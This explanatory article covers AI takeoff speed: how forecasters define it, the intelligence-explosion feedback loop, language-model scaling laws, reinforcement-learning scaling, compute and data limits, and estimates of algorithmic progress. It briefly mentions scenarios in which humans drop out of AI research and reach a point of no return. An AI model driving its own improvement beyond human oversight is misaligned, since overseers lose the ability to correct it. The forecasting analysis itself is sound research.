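# Scaling laws, algorithmic progress and the speed of AI takeoff

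## What is takeoff speed, and which trends are thought to set it?

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from about human-level ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

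Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives practical reasons why takeoff speed matters. A faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear warning of danger and the point where it is too late to act. It leaves safety researchers less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also gives AI progress less time to spread around the world, so one company or country is more likely to end up far ahead of the rest.

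### Where the clock starts and stops

Forecasters define "human-level" and "far beyond" differently, so they measure takeoff over different periods. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the summary of his report, measures an earlier period that ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. It starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate all of them.

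In that definition, "readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are enough computer chips to run AI in place of everyone now doing the task, so a brilliant system that exists in only a handful of copies would not qualify. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He chose this earlier period because he thinks people disagree more about how AI gets from hugely useful to human-level than about what happens afterwards.

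The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of named milestones to describe AI progress. The lowest in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an Automated Coder, which can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. The next is a Superhuman AI Researcher. Under the test in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on the AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A higher milestone is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task. The highest is artificial superintelligence, where the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The group's takeoff forecasts cover the period from one of the lower milestones to artificial superintelligence.

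An AI researcher of this kind need not be good at law or medicine. The takeoff period as AI Futures defines it could therefore begin partway through Davidson's and before Bostrom's. Two people could agree on the date of every event and still report different takeoff speeds because they are measuring different periods.

All these measures track what AI can do. Others track its effect on the world, and Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* calls the two "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff". Impact takeoff could be slower or faster than capabilities takeoff. Regulation might keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades, or businesses might adopt advanced systems much faster than they adopted earlier, less capable ones. The best-known impact definition comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who proposed that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete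 four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. People would then live through several years of strangely fast growth before growth reached an unprecedented rate. The weakness of any such measure is that economic output may lag behind capabilities, so dangerous capabilities could exist well before they show up in economic statistics.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for human-level AI) and "superintelligence" too vague to put dates on, and proposes measuring AI's effect on technological progress instead. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Her measure is how many years of progress those fields would then make in each calendar year, at the pace people have kept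 up over roughly the past twenty years. A value of 1 would mean the pace had not changed, while 100 would mean a century's worth of progress every year.

Cotra describes a fast-takeoff view in which AI first improves itself through software alone, while physical technology barely advances, and the reading then jumps to centuries of progress or more. In the slow-takeoff view, AI still speeds up its own improvement, but robots and factories have to contribute too, and the reading climbs more gradually. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff, because they think the reading will rise slightly above 1 or that science will need AI just to keep it at 1.

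She also warns that comparing forecasts can mislead, because people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean something mild by it. Their predicted takeoff looks long because it starts early, even if they expect the later, more dramatic events at the same time as everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists other events people may be forecasting, including the point when humans are functionally out of the loop in AI research and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A takeoff forecast is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies both the start and the end.

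### Compute, data and algorithms

Forecasters mostly start from the same inputs, whichever end points they use to define takeoff. These inputs are training compute, data and algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that developers use to train a model. Data is what the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods for training and running the model, including the design of the network, the learning procedure and many small tricks that reduce wasted computation.

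Data is hard to place in this scheme because it can grow in amount or improve in quality. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought groups more data of a similar kind with more compute, since developers usually scale up both together, and counts techniques for obtaining better data as software. Davidson's model has no separate input for data. The AI Futures Project assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, although Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, suspects that modelling data properly would make its forecast dates slightly later. "Software progress" therefore usually covers both better algorithms and better data. It means the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability.

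That definition lets forecasters put everything on one scale. If developers can train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute they needed five years ago, each operation is worth ten of the old ones. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency since some reference date:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Take some invented growth rates. Training compute grows 4× a year. Better algorithms double efficiency each year and better data multiplies it by another 1.5, so software efficiency grows 3×. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12× a year. If a government or a chip shortage froze training compute at its present level, growth would fall to 3× a year. (That holds only if researchers would have found the same software gains without ever-larger machines to try them on.)

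Because the inputs multiply, the fair way to divide the credit between them is on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition.

| Input (invented figures) | Growth per year | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4× | 0.60 | 56% |
| Better algorithms | 2× | 0.30 | 28% |
| Better data | 1.5× | 0.18 | 16% |
| Effective compute | 12× | 1.08 | 100% |

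Davidson further splits training compute into the money spent on the largest training run times the number of operations a dollar buys, so compute can grow because spending rises or because chips improve. He then treats takeoff as a distance, measured in effective compute, that developers cover at some speed. If the end point of a takeoff needed 1,000 times the effective compute of the starting point, developers would cover the distance in about 2.8 years if effective compute grew 12× a year, or about 6.3 years if it grew 3× a year.

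Davidson's framework makes the substantial assumption that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020, and that software progress only reduces that amount. If the old methods could not have produced some ability at any scale, the value of the discovery that made it possible cannot be expressed as a multiple of old compute. Forethought makes a related distinction between efficiency improvements, where a new system does about the same thing more cheaply, and capability improvements, where it does something new or does it better. Effective compute suits efficiency improvements much better, though the boundary is blurry, since a developer who learns to train models more cheaply can spend the saving on a bigger one.

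### The feedback loop

The arithmetic so far assumes that growth rates stay steady. Most of the interest in takeoff comes from an argument that they would not, which predates all of these models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

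Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit that the process Good described can repeat. One AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. This is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and even if the gains soon taper off without leading to an explosion.

Applied to software, the loop looks like this:

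better AI → more research labour → better software → better AI

If an AI system can do some of the work of an AI researcher, running many copies of it adds to the labour available for research. This labour produces better software, which can add still more research labour in two ways. It may let developers train a more capable model, whose copies are better researchers. Or it may let them run the same model with less computation. If each copy needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many copies. At present, human researchers do part of the work in every turn of this feedback loop. The loop could run without them after the full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of an AI company's human researchers.

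AI can improve hardware too, but more slowly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) separates the software loop from a loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. The loops differ mainly in the delay between having an improvement and using it. New software needs a training run, which takes months, though some refinements to an existing model take far less time. With a new chip design, factories have to adopt it and produce a stock of the chips before anyone can train on them. Making more chips than the existing factories can produce means building new ones, which takes years.

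Ord uses "generation time" for the time a loop takes to complete one turn. For a given gain per turn, a shorter generation time means faster growth. Suppose each turn doubles AI's ability to do research. If a turn takes three months, that ability doubles four times in a year, a 16× gain. If a turn takes two years, the gain averages about 1.4× per year.

Hardware work is also likely to be automated later than software work. AI companies can watch their own researchers and collect whatever data they need to imitate them. In chip-making, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, experiments have to happen in the physical world, and running a factory without people requires advanced robots. This is why attention has focused on a *software intelligence explosion*, meaning accelerating progress that AI drives by improving AI software, without needing more or better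 chips. If improving software alone couldn't keep progress accelerating, improving software and hardware together still might, which is close to what Cotra means by a slow takeoff.

### Does the loop outrun the difficulty?

People tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last, which works against the loop. The loop supplies more researchers, but continued progress also requires more of them, and people disagree about whether the supply or the requirement grows faster.

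Suppose that, in the invented example, compute is frozen and AI does all the research. The latest doubling of software efficiency took a year, and it doubled the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the next one takes about nine months and the one after that takes even less. If each needs three times as much work, the next one takes eighteen months, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. Forecasters have a standard equation for this, and their dispute is over how much more work each doubling needs than the last.

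The AI Futures Project expects the quality of AI researchers, especially their "research taste", to matter more than their number. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. On this view, takeoff speed depends on how fast AI gets better at finding ideas compared with how fast ideas become harder to find.

Forethought considers it plausible that the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that it is too weak even to sustain itself. They disagree less about the near future. Forethought points out that replacing a limited human staff with a vast automated one should bring a burst of progress even if the loop is weak, and Naam expects AI to advance at a rate that almost no other technology has matched. They disagree about whether,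 after the burst, each further gain will take less time than the one before it, or more.

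## How much capability do more compute and data buy?

Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends partly on how much capability each extra unit of compute adds. Researchers have measured this most carefully for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They express the results as scaling laws, formulas fitted to data on how a model's error changes with its size, training data and training compute.

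The error in these formulas is called the loss, and lower is better. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, which is e to the power of −2.

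### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. They found that loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, so multiplying any of these by a fixed factor cut the loss by a fixed percentage, as long as the others weren't in short supply. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute in the best way cut it by about 11%.

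"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that extra compute should mostly go into bigger models. A developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and disagreed. In their results, model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trace part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan's group planned it for one fixed length of training, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be. To test their own answer, Hoffmann and colleagues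 trained a model called Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget, a quarter of its parameters and more than four times its text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. (The rebalancing was itself an efficiency gain, since it cost no extra compute.)

Their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word of natural text with certainty. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for having finite data. The two penalties compete for the same budget, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute C ≈ 6ND.

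The constants in the 2022 paper were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula with these constants fitted them badly. The constants had lost precision to rounding, and the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's group had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected fit agrees with the 20:

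L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### What ten times the compute buys

The table applies the corrected formula to a compute budget close to Chinchilla's and to budgets ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger. Each row uses the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
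| 6 × 10²³ | 74 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.973 | 0.156 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 780 billion | 13 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 trillion | 39 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that is still removable, so the first three increases lower the loss by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023. Halving the removable loss takes about 49 times as much compute. Returns per operation diminish steeply, but on this curve more compute always lowers the loss.

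The lower rows are less reliable than the upper ones. The original experiments used models with at most 16 billion parameters, and the standard error on E alone is 0.03, a large fraction of the gap that remains in the last row. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs that used less compute and compared its predictions with the results of runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

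### From loss to ability

In the table, the first tenfold increase raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%. By the formula, 100 times the compute lowers the loss by less than 5%. Yet Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before, and users easily noticed those steps. Loss is an average over all text, most of which is easy, so a small change in loss can hide a large change in whether a model completes a difficult proof.

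Test scores are hard to read for another reason. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The same gain in capability might take one model from 5% to 50% on a test and another from 95% to 99.7%, so progress on any single benchmark can look like a sudden leap or a stall even when capability is growing steadily.

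Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, which put them all on one scale. The fit used no information about dates or compute, yet the capability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line, at 0.55 units a year. A rise of 0.55 units corresponds to about a 7.6-fold increase in a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete at a given success rate. Equal steps on the capability scale may therefore correspond to multiplications of a more practical measure. A single number hides differences between models. Claude models did better at coding than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on a test that uses images.

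The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. According to the group's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

The slower figure gives a rough upper limit on the gains from pre-training compute. If compute for non-reasoning models grew about 5× a year, in line with Epoch's long-run trend, and was responsible for all of their gains, ten times the compute would have added 8 or 9 ECI points. Better software also contributed, so the true figure is lower. Nobody can reliably say how much lower, because public data rarely include cases where a developer changed only the compute. Grok 4 is a reason to be cautious about the gains from scale. Transformer's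 *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Much of the recent jump in reasoning came from reinforcement learning (RL). A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time looking for a scaling law for this stage. They held back 1,000 maths problems, tested the model on them as training went on, and fitted the success rate R with an S-curve:

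R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start of training, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate climbs. If B is 2, about the value for their best recipe, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain over a ninefold increase in compute. After that, more of the same training adds very little.

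Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run, and the remaining 50,000 followed it closely. Fitting the curve early matters because some methods that look better with little compute level off at lower performance.

This kind of ceiling depends on the recipe and the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, and a larger model surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Developers can therefore use the S-curve to see when a recipe is nearing its limit, but not to predict when RL as a whole will stop producing gains.

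*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most RL runs end long before performance plateaus, and in that range a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits well. Its forecasts in maths were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, but those in coding and planning were more erratic. Doubling is a short extrapolation compared with the many factors of ten in pre-training.

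Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, by letting it write more tokens of reasoning first. Ord compared this with using more compute for reinforcement learning (RL), based on charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models on a maths competition. About 100 times more compute at answering time raised the score from 20% to 80%. The same proportional increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. He estimates more roughly that a gain the size of a whole GPT generation would take a million times more RL compute.

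Scaling up RL was still good value at first because it started so small. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training cost, a rise of about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's own chart suggests that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord expected one or two more jumps from cheap RL, after which most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each use of the model.

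Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how lasting that burden is, and estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls very roughly 5–10× a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold because the price per token rose. If costs fell 10× a year, a task that costs $50,000 to automate at first might cost $500 two years later. Epoch also considers the 10,000× figure shaky, because it comes from the slopes of a few points on charts with missing labels, and because better RL methods can more than double the slope.

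The reply is strongest on cost. It gives weaker evidence that the most capable models will keep improving at the same rate, because it shows only that abilities models had a year ago are getting cheaper. Later evidence about the most capable models favours the optimists so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had a record ECI score of 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. The slowdown had not appeared in the index a year after Ord wrote, though this doesn't refute him, because he allowed for another jump or two.

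### How fast compute is growing, and what could stop it

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the most advanced ("frontier") language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year.

The largest training run on record has recently grown more slowly than that trend. In a note dated December 2, 2026, Our World in Data lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the model with the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The earlier record in Epoch's data was about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released fourteen months before. The record therefore less than doubled in that time, while growth of 5× a year would have raised it more than sixfold. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a much larger run could be missing. Still, the 5× figure describes the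 years since 2020 better than it describes the past year.

A shortage of chips doesn't seem to explain the gap. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training used 40% of that peak capacity, the whole site could repeat a run of Astra's estimated size in under three weeks. But developers also need those chips for experiments and for serving customers, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

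The limits look more serious over several years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled each year. A company can keep growing faster than the world's stock only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together held perhaps 15–20% at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and grew 4× a year while the world's stock kept tripling, they would hold about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as chip production.

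Production would then have to speed up, which takes money. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. To keep compute growing at 4× a year, that spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. But Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth.

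Power and construction also limit how fast compute can grow. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch expects to have 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2, should reach that size by January 2028. The largest single site would then have grown by only a little over 2× a year, although developers can train across several sites.

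Longer training runs have also increased compute, but there is less room to extend them further. Epoch AI finds that run times have grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer usually does better to start later with better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, 5× annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster.

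### The supply of data

By the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute requires about three times the text. A run of Astra's estimated size would need roughly 50 trillion tokens if it consisted entirely of pre-training. Developers often want more, because they train small models on extra text to make them cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, not the cost of using the model. People don't write two or three times as much each year, so demand that grows at this pace must eventually exceed the supply of human text.

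A data shortage would do little harm at first but would later make further scaling nearly worthless. Suppose we start from the first row of the earlier table, keep the data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, and put all further compute into a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the loss is 1.929, compared with 1.921 if the data grows too. With a thousand times the compute, it is 1.901 instead of 1.863, and no amount of compute can take it below 1.893.

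The formula treats every token as equally useful, but developers have worked hard to train on more useful ones. Epoch AI describes a shift from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text, which existing models write or rewrite for training. One use of synthetic text is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's output. Distillation can save a lot of compute, but it mainly reproduces abilities that some model already has, so it probably helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead.

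RL environments depend less on existing text. An environment is a task, such as repairing a program, together with a way to check the result. The model produces its own attempts, so one environment can yield a lot of training material. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. But RL needs more compute to teach a model the same amount. Ord estimates that it gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as next-token prediction does. RL also needs tasks with checkable answers, which are plentiful in maths and coding but scarcer in areas such as long-term business strategy.

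### If compute growth slowed

The table shows how long developers would need to increase effective compute 1,000-fold if compute growth slowed but software progress continued at its old rate. Both software rates are within the range Epoch AI considers plausible.

| Growth in training compute | Software improves 3× a year | Software improves 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
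| 2× a year | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| None | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |

The faster software improves, the less a compute slowdown matters. A complete halt in compute growth is also an extreme case, because better chips would increase the compute in each training run even if spending per run stayed flat. Chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the task-length measurements of the evaluation group METR, gives some reason to think that progress depends less on compute than people assumed. It estimates that time horizons grew about 10× a year in 2024 and 2025, up from about 3× before, even though compute costs grew no faster. RL had given developers a large gain for a small fraction of their training budget. The essay treats this gain as a temporary boost and expects progress to slow once RL takes up a sizeable part of spending. It also suggests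 that continued scaling would cost trillions of dollars after 2030.

If AI reaches about human level while compute is still growing several-fold a year, that growth will speed up takeoff whether or not AI can quickly improve its own software. If AI gets there after compute growth has slowed, further progress will have to come mostly from better software. In that case the table may be too optimistic, since researchers need compute for the experiments that improve software.

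## How fast is AI software improving, and how is that measured?

The faster AI software improves, the better it could make up for a slowdown in compute. Serious estimates of the rate range from about 3× to more than 10× a year. Researchers can't observe this rate directly. The cleanest test would be to retrain old models at full size with new methods and measure how much compute that saves. Instead, researchers infer the rate from models that companies have already released, using two main methods.

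### Tracking the least compute

The simpler method is to choose a level of capability and track the least training compute anyone has used to reach it. The rate of software progress is how fast that amount falls.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the example of two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher and used about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold saving in seven and a half months works out to about 40× a year.

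Scher repeated the exercise for models released between 2023 and 2025, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For score levels five points apart, Scher drew a line through the models that had each reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most gave a factor of 57.

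The individual lines ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, and the steepest one shows how the method can go wrong. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and it used a huge amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less. Software hadn't improved that much in a week. Grok 3 had used much more compute than the score required, although the line stays very steep even without it.

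Errors in the data also tend to push the result up, because underestimating a model's compute can create a false record, whereas overestimating it usually just drops the model from the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, largely because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. Missing models can also inflate the result. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models that used less compute had probably passed some of those levels earlier. Later small models therefore appear to have reduced the compute needed by more than they did.

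Even with perfect data, this method would measure what Scher calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Followers know the capability is possible and can train on the leader's output. Takeoff forecasts depend on how quickly the leading developer could advance with the same compute, and that rate could be quite different.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind at first told Scher that two inefficient models were driving the result. He withdrew that objection when Scher removed the two models and the median stayed at 16×. Shah still thought the method overstated catch-up progress, partly because developers tune newer models more heavily to benchmarks, but he agreed that 3× a year was too low.

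### Fitting a statistical model

The other method estimates how much capability improves with compute, and attributes the remaining improvement to software. Suppose a developer trains two models with the same methods and data. One uses ten times as much compute as the other and scores 60 instead of 50. A year later, a new model trained with the smaller amount of compute scores 55. With the old methods, those five extra points would have taken about 3.2 times the compute (the square root of ten), so software improved 3.2× in a year.

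The answer depends heavily on the first step. If ten times the compute had added only five points, the same new model would imply a 10× software improvement.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability by the loss on two standard collections of text, and adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token becomes more valuable over time:

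L = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the model's release date in years, and g and h are the rates at which better software stretches parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate g + h. (The formula has no floor E because their data couldn't pin it down.)

In their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), usually rounded to 3×. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before the first reasoning models. It also implies a reduction in compute of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, but the largest reductions in the data are below 10,000×.

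For a more recent estimate, Ho and colleagues used the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is what extra compute buys and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained with a single recipe. The average was 0.168. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly gain in efficiency is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

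This fits reasonably well with the measured growth in compute. The capability of the best models rose 0.55 units a year, so software would account for a little over half. Compute would have had to grow about 4.5× a year to account for the rest, which is close to the 5× that Epoch AI measures.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizons instead of benchmark scores. Within the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, ten times the compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8×. The time horizons of leading models doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Without better software, that would have required compute to grow about 14× a year. Compute grew only about 4× a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for software improvements.

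### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Measure of capability | Software progress per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 2.7× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, recalculated with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× (across Llama families) |
| The same, with k from all models at once | Combined benchmarks | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
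| The same, with compute and date fitted together | Combined benchmarks | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| The same, by tracking least compute | Combined benchmarks | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× (across capability levels) |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) | 2× to 30,000× (across capability levels) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |

Four of the seven rows use the same capability scale, yet their central estimates range from 2.7× to 20× a year. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much capability increases with compute. Using only the Llama 2 models gives an estimate of 4× a year for software progress, while using the Llama 3.1 models gives 20×, because capability rose less with compute in that family. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and had no strong reason to exclude Llama 3.1.

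Using all the models gives more data but probably too low an estimate of the rate of software progress. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so a line fitted to all of them counts some of the gains from software as gains from compute. Fitting compute and date together is meant to separate their effects, but the two are so closely correlated that this doesn't work well.

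The public data needed to measure software progress are also scarce. An estimate requires a model's release date, its training compute and a score comparable with those of older models. Leading companies often keep the compute secret, and few tests cover both old and new models because benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most score near the top. Comparing a single pair of models can therefore give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5 to the power of 12, or more than 240 million.

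Distillation also complicates the measurement, because researchers usually count the compute used to train the smaller model but not its teacher. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed by developers who are catching up, but not by the leader, who has to train the teacher first. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate of 6×, which fell to about 5× when they included them. The small difference is only mildly reassuring, because companies often don't disclose which of their models are distilled.

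Tuning to tests seems to be a smaller problem, on the evidence so far. The same researchers compared benchmarks on which leading companies had published their own results with other benchmarks. Models looked 0.12 capability units better on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The comparison can't rule out that models are improving faster on benchmarks in general than at real work.

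### Do all developers have equally good software?

The 2024 estimate treats software quality as depending only on the date, as if every developer in a given year had equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could bias the result in either direction, because developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their software is.

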